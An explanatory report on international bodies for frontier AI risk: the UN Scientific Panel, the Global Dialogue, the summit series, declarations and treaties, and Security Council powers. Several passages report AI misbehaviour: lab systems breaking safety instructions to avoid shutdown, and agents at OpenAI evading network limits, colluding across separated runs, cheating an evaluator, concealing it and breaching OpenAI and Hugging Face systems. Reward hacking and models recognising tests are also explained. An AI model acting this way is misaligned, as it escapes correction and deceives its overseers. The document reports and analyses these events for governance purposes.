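# International institutions for frontier AI risk: what exists, what is proposed and what powers they have

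## What is frontier AI risk, and what can an international institution do about it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse data and answer scientific questions, while a narrow system does one job, such as screening eye scans for disease. Since 2023 governments have tried to manage the risks of frontier models through summits, national offices that test models, a UN expert panel and a UN meeting on AI governance. In September 2026, 22 leaders urged UN members to explore a new international institution in their statement *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

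Because the definition is relative, the frontier keeps moving. In its *Preliminary Report*, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts, cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can finish doubled every four to seven months. A rule that listed today's models by name would be out of date within a year, so lawmakers need another criterion. One option is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A developer can estimate it in advance, but it is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do. Another option is a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers a duty such as more testing or a meeting of states. This is more directly related to the danger, but it requires measuring the ability. The Scientific Panel is pessimistic about that, because models now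 score almost perfectly on a growing number of standard tests and some may recognise when they are being tested. Leading developers already set their own thresholds and restrict models that exceed them, but there is no standard method or outside check.

### Misuse, loss of control and harm to societies

One risk is misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm. Breaking into a well-defended network or making a biological or chemical weapon takes skills that few people have, and a capable model might give a novice some of them. The Scientific Panel reports documented cases of criminals using AI to help with cyberattacks, while its warning about biotechnology concerns what advanced models may allow novices to do.

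Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. The concern has grown with AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. The Scientific Panel notes that AI systems in laboratory settings have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, told UN News that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His statement gives no probability of such harm. Laboratory behaviour also proves little about what happens outside the laboratory, though the signatories of the Call for Control could point to real cases in 2026 of systems getting round test safeguards and entering computer systems without permission.

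Harm to societies is a looser category that includes sexual deepfakes, the erosion of trust in information, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few firms and countries. Much of this harm does not require a frontier model. It also depends heavily on national policy. The Scientific Panel compares a relative employment decline of roughly 15% among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI with Danish data that show almost no effect, and concludes that the same technology can produce different outcomes under different institutions. If so, much of the remedy for lost jobs lies with national governments, and the case for an international body is weaker for lost jobs than for misuse or loss of control. Concentration of power is harder to treat as a domestic matter, because in most countries the firms concerned are foreign.

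The bodies do not all cover the same risks. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Scientific Panel at its first meeting that its mandate was deliberately broad, ranging from frontier systems to effects AI is already having (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The Call for Control is mostly about safety and security.

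### Why one regulator is not enough

A national regulator can demand tests from a company that sells in its market, fine the company or ban the product. But it cannot inspect a laboratory in another country, and its ban does not stop an attacker abroad from using the same model against domestic banks or hospitals. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, make this worse. The Scientific Panel points out that their developers cannot monitor or revoke the copies, and that further training can strip out the safeguards.

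Most regulators also have no frontier developer in their jurisdiction. According to the Panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. The United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China held 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, also lack the staff to assess a frontier model. Government experts who could assess one mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

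The United States and China, by contrast, could each regulate their own developers without asking anyone, but neither can regulate the other's. A government that fears losing a race also has a reason to regulate its own developers lightly. In *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson suspected that worry about China was behind the American government's refusal to sign the statement of the 2025 Paris summit.

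Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, does not accept that the gap is international. He argues that politicians are losing control of companies and mistake this for losing control of a technology. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports his view that the European Union and the American government could already hold the leading providers to account if they enforced European legislation and the laws against hacking. A worldwide agreement would take years, and the companies would carry on meanwhile. He is right about which governments have the power, since two or three jurisdictions could enforce their laws against most frontier developers. But his remedy depends on those jurisdictions wanting to act, and all other countries would have to wait for them to decide. It would also do little about a Chinese developer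 with no business in Europe or America.

### Seven things an institution can do

An international institution can be anything from a committee of scientists to a corps of inspectors. Such institutions can perform seven functions, and most existing organisations perform only some of them.

| Function | What it involves | An example from outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assess evidence | Experts review research and report what they know and dispute | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviews climate science for governments. |
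| Convene states | Governments meet on a schedule or after a trigger | Parties to the Montreal Protocol meet every year on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. |
| Set standards | Members agree on common rules or methods | The International Civil Aviation Organization writes safety standards for international flight. |
| Test products | Specialists examine the product itself | The World Health Organization assesses the quality and safety of vaccines before UN agencies buy them. |
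| Verify compliance | Inspectors check that members keep an agreement | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites for signs that a state has diverted material to weapons. |
| Enforce rules | Members impose a cost on a rule-breaker, or stop it | The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its nuclear test in 2006. |
| Share benefits | Members spread access to the technology or its products | Under a World Health Organization framework, vaccine makers that receive influenza samples promise to set aside supplies for a pandemic. |

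Testing, verification and enforcement are easy to confuse. Testing an AI model, usually called evaluation, means finding out what it can do and how it behaves. Verification means checking that a state or company is keeping an agreement. A laboratory can evaluate a model thoroughly without any agreement in place. An inspector who confirms that a company ran a promised test may still not know whether the model is dangerous. Enforcement comes after both and is often the job of a different body.

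Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, likened the institution he wants to the IAEA, which verifies whether states keep their nuclear undertakings. If the IAEA's governing board finds that a state has broken them, the agency can withdraw its own assistance and report the matter to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. An AI agency on that model would have inspectors but very little power to punish. The Call for Control similarly proposes an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds, and it does not mention enforcement.

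Benefit-sharing doesn't reduce risk directly, but it gives countries a reason to join. Those without a frontier developer have little reason to accept duties if they get nothing in return, especially if their governments already feel left behind.

### Declarations, recommendations and treaties

The same sentence can have very different legal force depending on the kind of document states put it in. A text is binding if it creates a legal duty.

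A political declaration creates no legal obligations, though leaders or companies that sign one and break it may damage their reputations. The signatories of the Call for Control ask for "mandatory" testing before release, but only a legislature could make it mandatory. The Call also creates no agency and defines no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. The Paris Call of November 2026, which companies signed beside governments, has the same weakness. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, did not object to its content, but he told Global News, in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, that such promises fail when no regulator follows up on them.

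A UN recommendation usually takes the form of a General Assembly resolution. All 193 member states can vote on these resolutions, so they involve more countries than agreements signed by smaller groups. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can only make recommendations to states. Its binding decisions concern the UN's own affairs, such as the budget and the creation of UN bodies. It could therefore set up the Scientific Panel by resolution, but governments do not have to act on the Panel's findings. UN India, in *AI explained*, describes the Panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory.

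A treaty does create duties, but only for the states that join it, and many treaties let members withdraw after giving notice. The Security Council can bind every UN member because each accepted a treaty, the UN Charter, when it joined. The best argument for declarations is that they can be made quickly, while treaties are slow to negotiate and slower to ratify. The Call for Control had signatures from 22 leaders on the day it was launched. But declarations may never become binding. Olson complained that the 2025 Paris summit could have turned the voluntary commitments from earlier summits into requirements to test models before release, but left them unchanged.

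Even a treaty on frontier AI would normally bind governments, and governments build few of the models. According to the Scientific Panel, private companies built 91% of notable models in 2025, and those companies decide on safeguards and release. An international institution with authority over states can bind companies only if the states impose its rules on them. In civil aviation, for example, an international standard affects an airline because its government writes the standard into national law and can ground aircraft that don't meet it. The European Union is a partial exception, since its regulations apply to companies directly, but its members gave it that power through treaties over decades.

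An AI institution could try to deal directly with companies instead of going through states, but it would then depend on the companies' consent for everything, including access to their models. The Paris Call takes this approach. It has the advantage of bringing together governments and the people who run the laboratories, but companies can leave. An institution could compel a developer to submit to testing or delay a release only if the state where the developer operates had that power in domestic law and was willing to use it.

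### From Bletchley to Geneva

Two sets of meetings, the AI summits and the UN process, produced the present arrangements. Countries take turns hosting the summits, and each host shapes the agenda. The UN process works through resolutions and reports.

The summits moved away from safety after the first two. Olson noted the change of name from "AI Safety Summit" in Britain to "AI Action Summit" in France, and found the Paris text more concerned with economic opportunity. That text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (reproduced by Digital Watch), still commended the earlier meetings for their work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments launched there, but added little to them. The two calls of late 2026, both from outside the summit series, brought the subject back.

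- **November 2023, Bletchley Park.** Countries at the first summit agreed that people should make and use AI safely, and promised policies that include transparency and testing, as reported in The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation, new scientific network*. The summit also announced the plan for what became the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*.
- **May 2024, Seoul.** AI companies made the Frontier Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises about managing the risks of their models.
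- **September 2024, New York.** The High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts whom Guterres had appointed, published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. It recommended the creation of a scientific panel, as Guterres later reminded the Panel's members. It did not recommend an agency with powers to verify and enforce, though it left the option open in case the risks grew more serious. The same month the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology in which states committed themselves to creating the panel and a dialogue on AI governance.
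- **February 2025, Paris.** Participants from over 100 countries attended, according to EIN Presswire's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). By Olson's count 60 countries signed the final statement. The United States and Britain refused, and the British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance.
- **August 2025, New York.** The General Assembly established the Scientific Panel, after negotiations among governments that Onmanorama (2026) describes.
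- **February 2026, New Delhi.** India hosted the AI Impact Summit. Switzerland offered to hold the next one and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported.
- **July 2026, Geneva.** The Scientific Panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time on 6 and 7 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans its next annual report for the second session, in New York in May 2027.
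- **21 September 2026.** Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control.
- **9 November 2026.** The Élysée (2026), the French president's office, published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security*.
- **21–22 June 2027, Geneva.** Switzerland will host the next summit. Its two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity and the trustworthy, safe use of AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Albert Rosti, the Swiss minister who announced the dates, said that Switzerland wants to establish stable processes for international dialogue on AI.

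## Who assesses the risks for the world's governments?

Two groups of experts write international assessments of frontier AI, and Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. The UN's Scientific Panel covers the benefits of AI as well as its harms. The group that writes the *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the Bletchley summit and concentrates on the risks of general-purpose models. Neither group can order a company or a government to do anything, so their influence depends on whether governments believe them. That depends largely on who picks the experts, who checks their drafts and what evidence they can get.

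### Forty members and a four-page resolution

The UN General Assembly founded the Panel through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution gives the Panel 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and represent neither their governments nor their employers. They synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They must give the Assembly one summary report a year, and can add shorter thematic briefs when they think one is necessary. Their reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so the Panel can describe what a measure would probably achieve but cannot tell governments to adopt it. Its remit excludes military AI.

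Guterres chose the candidates through an open call. More than 2,600 people from 140 countries applied, according to *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026). He had to balance expertise, discipline, region and gender, and to consider government nominees. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve. Candidates also had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep those disclosures up to date. The Assembly did not specify who judges a conflict of interest, what would disqualify a member or whether the public may read the disclosures. It did require voluntary donations to the Panel to be public.

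In February 2026 the Assembly appointed all 40 members of the Panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegation objected to the Panel itself, calling it an overreach of the UN's mandate. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, nevertheless sit on it. The members come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two each. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members elected Bengio, a Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

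### A first report in six weeks

The Panel met for the first time in March and had to publish before the Global Dialogue opened in July. Bengio explained its methods to the Assembly on 19 June (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). The members divided the subject among seven working groups: AI science; uses in society; economics; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; individual wellbeing and child safety; and management and governance. Any member could read another group's drafts or attend its meetings. After a retreat in Madrid in April, a smaller group with at least one volunteer from each working group made the urgent editorial decisions. Bengio did not describe any formal outside review, but he said the Panel might later set up a way to consult other experts.

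Ressa told reporters at the launch that the members wrote the text in about a month and a half, using figures up to May, according to the UN Transcripts record of the press conference. As an example of how quickly such figures go out of date, she said the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be too hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Such scores measure knowledge and reasoning but provide little evidence about whether anyone can control the model.

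The most important finding for governments from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is what it calls an evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence before they act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. Existing rules don't solve this problem. The Panel counts dozens of governance instruments that try to build ethics and human rights into AI systems, but finds that their effectiveness is rarely measured. It describes the institutions that could independently assess capabilities and risks as embryonic.

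The quality of the evidence in the report varies. As evidence of benefits, the Panel cites AlphaFold, a system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins and that over 3 million researchers use. It also cites automated chemistry laboratories that found new materials more than ten times faster. Among the harms, it links sycophancy, in which a chatbot reinforces what a user already believes, to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, so several incidents show that the harm is possible but not how common it is. The forecasts are even less precise. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* reports that the Panel expects a shift towards AI agents in the near term, perhaps slowed by shortages of energy and good data, and self-improving AI over a longer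 period.

The Panel also wrote by consensus. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports Ressa's explanation that the members deliberately included only findings with broad scientific agreement. At the launch she called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and the minimum on which all 40 members agreed. That slightly overstates the agreement, because a disclaimer in the report says no member need endorse every point. Consensus makes it hard for a government to dismiss the report as the work of one faction. But it also means the report covers disputed risks less fully, and governments most need advice on those. The Panel could deal with this by printing its disagreements at length, since its members describe their mandate as documenting scientific disagreement as well as consensus.

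Reporters at the launch asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa added that Washington, Beijing and Manila can all use a report without prescriptions. However, both co-chairs find it hard to keep to the evidence when they speak in public. UN News (2026) quoted Ressa as saying that the risks to societies, security and the human species are already "too high", which is a judgement about how much risk people should accept as well as a reading of the evidence.

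### The brief on loss of control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, the day Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control. The brief describes events between May and July at OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got round network restrictions and communicated across test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps. FinanzNachrichten's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a software tool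 not designed for communication between agents.

In the brief, the Panel distinguishes two kinds of failure. A system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands a request, and its developer can often fix this by making it more competent. A misaligned system pursues a goal that conflicts with what its users want, and greater competence makes this problem worse because the system gets better at planning toward that goal.

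The Panel traces such goals to training. Developers reward a model for scoring well on a task, and the model may learn to get the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. It may even learn to interfere with the scoring, which they call reward tampering. Bengio says that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three were present together at OpenAI.

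The Panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, and wider research. The sequence of events is well supported, since the developer, the victim and an outside investigator have all described it. There is also evidence that the agents had information about the limits they broke. ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026) quotes the Panel's statement that the agents described their actions as unauthorised in their written reasoning, while the logs show that they took those actions anyway and tried to conceal them. A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what caused its behaviour, but here it matches the record of what the agents did.

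It is less clear how far the case generalises, because these agents were working on cybersecurity tasks, where the assignment is often to find a way into a computer system. An agent that books travel or sorts invoices has had different training and has fewer opportunities to behave this way. Bengio replies that this was not an isolated observation of misaligned goals, and the laboratory cases in the preliminary report support him. But neither he nor the report shows how often misaligned goals appear in ordinary use.

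The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control or give a probability or date for one, but it refuses to treat the uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. Its press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), contains the more alarming claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". One breach cannot establish that, especially when the Panel itself says the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. A day later, the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026) had the Panel warning against "apocalyptic" rhetoric. Governments that read only the coverage could have concluded either that safeguards were failing or that the fears were exaggerated.

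Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to the brief's choice of case and its framing. Virginia Dignum had served on the advisory body that proposed the Panel. The three argue that the brief turns a failure of corporate oversight into a technical mystery and neglects the established tool of holding companies liable. This criticism is partly unfair. In a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the Panel lists failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, all of which were the company's responsibility. Qinghua Lu, a Panel member who works on AI engineering, also pointed to incident reporting and independent scrutiny in aviation and medicine. But liability is missing from both the press release and the Panel's summary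 of the brief. The Panel may lay out policy options without choosing among them, so it could have included liability.

### How the climate panel works

The Scientific Panel resembles the *International AI Safety Report* more closely than it resembles its obvious model, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which dates from 1988. The report, however, has no UN mandate.

| Step | Scientific Panel | IPCC | *International AI Safety Report* |
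|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the experts? | The Secretary-General proposes 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them. | Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. A bureau that governments elect selects them. | The chair leads the choice of writers. Governments nominate people to an advisory panel. |
| Who sets the questions? | The members do, within a broad mandate. | Governments agree on the outline of each report. | The chair and writers do, within a remit on general-purpose AI. |
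| Who reviews the drafts? | The members review each other's drafts and may consult outsiders informally. | Outside experts comment first, then experts and governments together. | Outside reviewers and the advisory panel comment. |
| Who approves the summary? | The members do, by broad consensus. | Governments do, line by line. | The chair and writers do. |
| How long is a cycle? | One year, with briefs in between | Six to seven years | About one year, with short updates in between |

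In line-by-line approval, government delegates meet with the scientists and agree on every sentence of the summary for policymakers. The process is slow, and oil-exporting states have fought over single words. It is useful because a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dispute it later in negotiations. The scientists remain responsible for the evidence and the underlying chapters.

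No government has approved the Scientific Panel's reports, so a delegate to the Global Dialogue can call a finding mistaken without contradicting anything their government has agreed to. But without government approval, the Panel publishes faster and no state can weaken its text. This speed is decisive for frontier AI. If governments had founded a panel when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and run it at the IPCC's pace, they would receive its full set of reports in late 2028 at the earliest.

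Tony Oweke negotiated over this design on behalf of a bloc of 134 developing countries. He recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and a loose link to the Panel, through which they could give it administrative guidance. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke also concedes that the IPCC's approval sessions have become harder as climate policy has grown more political. Line-by-line approval might be harder still for AI, because the two leading countries are already rivals over it.

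### Does the world need two reports?

Bengio's other group published the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) in February, the same month the General Assembly appointed the Panel. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government office that tests models, provides its secretariat. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* describes the report as 220 pages long, with contributions from 100 experts. It covers deepfakes, manipulation, job losses and the danger that AI's scientific abilities will help people make new biological weapons. Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been only theoretical until the past year, but that he now saw early evidence of deception, cheating and models recognising the situation they were in.

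The two reports cover much of the same ground on misuse, loss of control and the weakness of tests. The people involved also overlap. Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, notes that several members of its community contributed to the UN report, and the scientific adviser to the chair of the safety report also works at Mila. Agreement between the reports is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

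The Panel and the safety report differ most in breadth and standing. The Panel examines agriculture, education and the unequal spread of computing power, which matter more to many governments than the behaviour of models they will never build. It also includes experts from Russia and Iran, and its authority comes from the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. The safety report has a longer record, since its first full edition came out in January 2025. It also has more room for technical detail than the Panel's preliminary report, which covers the whole subject in about 60 pages.

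Merging them would save time for experts and for small foreign ministries that have to read both. It would also put the more technical of the two under a mandate that the Assembly can change. Bengio evidently wants to keep both. Days after his appointment to the Panel, he pledged continued support for the safety report at a February session recorded in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). A sensible division would be for the safety report to review frontier risks in detail and for the Panel to draw on that review, as its mandate to synthesise existing research allows. The Panel would then have more time for questions that the safety report does not cover.

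### Who checks the Panel?

Oweke mainly criticises the Scientific Panel's procedures. The Panel has no plenary, the meeting of all member states that, at the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, sets the rules on conflicts of interest, how reports are prepared and how decisions are made. Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and, in his account, settled for a vague resolution because it was politically convenient. Tucker and colleagues similarly list the Panel's opacity among their objections.

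The Panel's defenders can answer that its members did work out a procedure. Guterres told them at their first meeting that they would set their own working methods, and Bengio described these to the Assembly in some detail. The Assembly also has some influence over the Panel. The co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. During the session that opens in September 2027, the Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms of reference, more than a year before the first members' terms end. A plenary, by contrast, would let governments obstruct unwelcome findings.

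The Panel's members wrote their own rules and can change them, and the resolution gives outside scientists no procedure for challenging a finding. The Panel could fix much of this without a plenary by publishing its rules, its members' interests and its drafts, and by inviting comments from governments and scientists while keeping the final decision for itself.

Oweke also doubts that the Panel can stay independent of the industry. Four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology firms, some of which have been accused of suppressing their own employees' research. The resolution allows at most two members per affiliation but sets no limit for the industry as a whole. Because the Panel works by consensus, four determined members could have disproportionate influence.

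Ressa addressed the question by name in a speech to the Assembly nine days after his article appeared. She admitted that the members had felt the pull of governments and of a field that depends heavily on industry money, but insisted that they had "held the line". There is also a practical case for including industry scientists, since much of the knowledge about frontier models is inside companies and a panel without them would know less. Neither Oweke nor Tucker and colleagues identify a finding that an employer changed. The September brief counts in the Panel's favour because it described OpenAI's failures. A brief on Google DeepMind would be a harder test, because Panel member Joëlle Barral works there.

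The Panel's independence from the UN is a smaller worry, though governments wanted a different arrangement. Oweke recalls that they did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, and preferred to draw on staff from many UN bodies. Amandeep Gill, who heads that office, now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The Panel says that the secretariat supports its work without directing the science, and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves its findings. The Panel depends on others for money. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to find support within existing resources and encouraged states, companies and foundations to donate, and Bengio used his briefing to ask governments to pay for more in-person meetings.

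The Panel's most serious limitation is its access to evidence. The resolution gives it no right to test a model, inspect a laboratory or demand a company's records. It would have had little to assess in its brief on OpenAI if the two companies had not disclosed what happened and METR had not investigated it. The IPCC doesn't collect its own data either, but public agencies and universities run most of the satellites and weather stations that climate science depends on. Frontier AI developers own the equivalent data in their field, and the most important data are about models they have not released.

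After the brief, Guterres encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with the Panel, but left the decision to them. Some national institutes test unreleased models and could share what they learn with the Panel if their agreements with developers allow it. There is also a case for keeping the Panel out of the laboratories, because companies would probably demand confidentiality in exchange for access. The Panel, whose job is to inform 193 governments, would then hold evidence it couldn't publish. Requiring developers to report serious incidents would serve the Panel better than private access, but only governments can impose that requirement.

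Timing is another problem, because an annual report will always describe older models than the ones on sale. The members anticipated this and promised to update the preliminary report during the year and to publish briefs as events required. The September brief came out about two months after OpenAI disclosed the breach, which is fast for an international body. Oweke warns that briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the Panel did publish this one as an "advance unedited version". It has promised to post revised versions and list the earlier ones beside them, so readers can at least see what was corrected.

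## What can the United Nations decide about AI?

The UN General Assembly can recommend almost any AI policy to governments, but its recommendations are not binding. The Security Council can give governments binding orders if none of its five permanent members vetoes them. In 2026, most of the UN's activity on AI consisted of meetings without votes.

### The Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same resolution as the Scientific Panel. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups meet once a year for up to two days alongside another UN event, alternating between Geneva and New York. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the co-chairs choose the main topics.

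The possible topics listed in the resolution include safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in capacity between countries, the social and economic effects of AI, the compatibility of national approaches, human rights, human oversight, and open-source software, data and models. Military AI is excluded. The general aim is to make AI serve the UN's development goals and to narrow digital divides, so a session could fulfil the mandate while barely discussing frontier risk.

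The only document a session has to produce is a summary by the co-chairs. Governments neither vote on it nor sign it. The summary is therefore weaker than a political declaration such as the Call for Control, because critics can at least remind leaders that they signed a declaration.

For the second session, the co-chairs will also consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. The Assembly will receive these when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, during its session that opens in September 2027. At that review, it may also decide whether to continue the Dialogue. The understandings won't bind anyone either, but they would be the first text from the Dialogue that governments had agreed on.

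### The first session in Geneva

Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, both ambassadors to the UN, chaired the first session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

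Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica, 2026). He is unlikely to have meant this literally, since every UN member could take part in the Assembly's resolutions on AI. If he meant summits and similar forums, about two-thirds of the delegations in Geneva were new to them. The Bletchley summit, for example, had included fewer than 30 countries.

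The main disagreement was about priorities. The organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions in the six months before the session. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Tammsaar gave one reason for this difference in an interview with UN News before the meeting: frontier developers are concentrated in two countries, and developing countries worry that AI is moving so fast that they may never catch up.

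The richer participants also disagreed with one another. The United States took part only at working level, and Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Roberto Viola, speaking for the EU, called for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

The co-chairs' summary has room for all of these views. They found four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

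- AI holds great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Unequal computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit, so countries need sustained investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

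This list would probably not require any government to change a policy. None of the four points mentions frontier models or testing before release. According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, civil society groups had wanted the summary to include prohibitions on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that uses lethal force, and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse. None of these is among the areas of convergence.

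Opinions of the session differ according to what people expected from it. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned in January against two days of scripted national statements, and recommended treating the first two sessions as one process with serious work in between. At an off-the-record discussion that Tanner and colleagues held two weeks after Geneva, some experts described the session as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape the direction of AI governance, while others found the session abstract. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, stress that it came while other avenues for cooperation are closing. The second session will be in New York in May 2027, and by then it should be clear whether the NYU advice has had any effect.

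### What the Assembly and the Security Council could do

The General Assembly can do more than advise governments. It could create an AI office within the UN and pay for it from the UN budget, which all members must fund. It could also start negotiations on a treaty, as it did for cybercrime. After five years, those negotiations led to a convention that the Assembly adopted in December 2024 and that binds the states that ratify it. No country has a veto in the Assembly. The United States was unable to stop the appointment of the Scientific Panel's members, and it could also lose a vote on starting treaty negotiations. But the United States and China could each decline to join the resulting treaty.

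The Security Council can act against a state without its consent. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order sanctions and other measures, or authorise the use of force, and every UN member has to carry out its decisions. A resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or Britain.

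The UN Charter does not define a "threat to the peace", and the Security Council has interpreted the phrase broadly, applying it in 2014 to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings* said that the danger of AI systems escaping control in ways that affect international security was "squarely within the Security Council's mandate". That seems legally right, at least for a serious cross-border incident.

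The Security Council has already used Chapter VII to regulate private behaviour. In resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, it ordered every state to pass and enforce laws that stop private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could order states to require tests of any AI model that might help someone build such a weapon. It would apply to companies through national law, as a treaty would, but without years of ratification. It would also cause resentment. Several governments complained in 2004 that the Council's fifteen members were legislating for everyone else, and many of the countries that came to Geneva would have the same complaint about AI.

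The veto is the larger obstacle. An order to regulate frontier developers would most affect the American and Chinese governments, and either can block it.

### The Council's meeting of 23 September 2026

Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened another in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Council members also held informal sessions on disinformation and on trustworthy AI.

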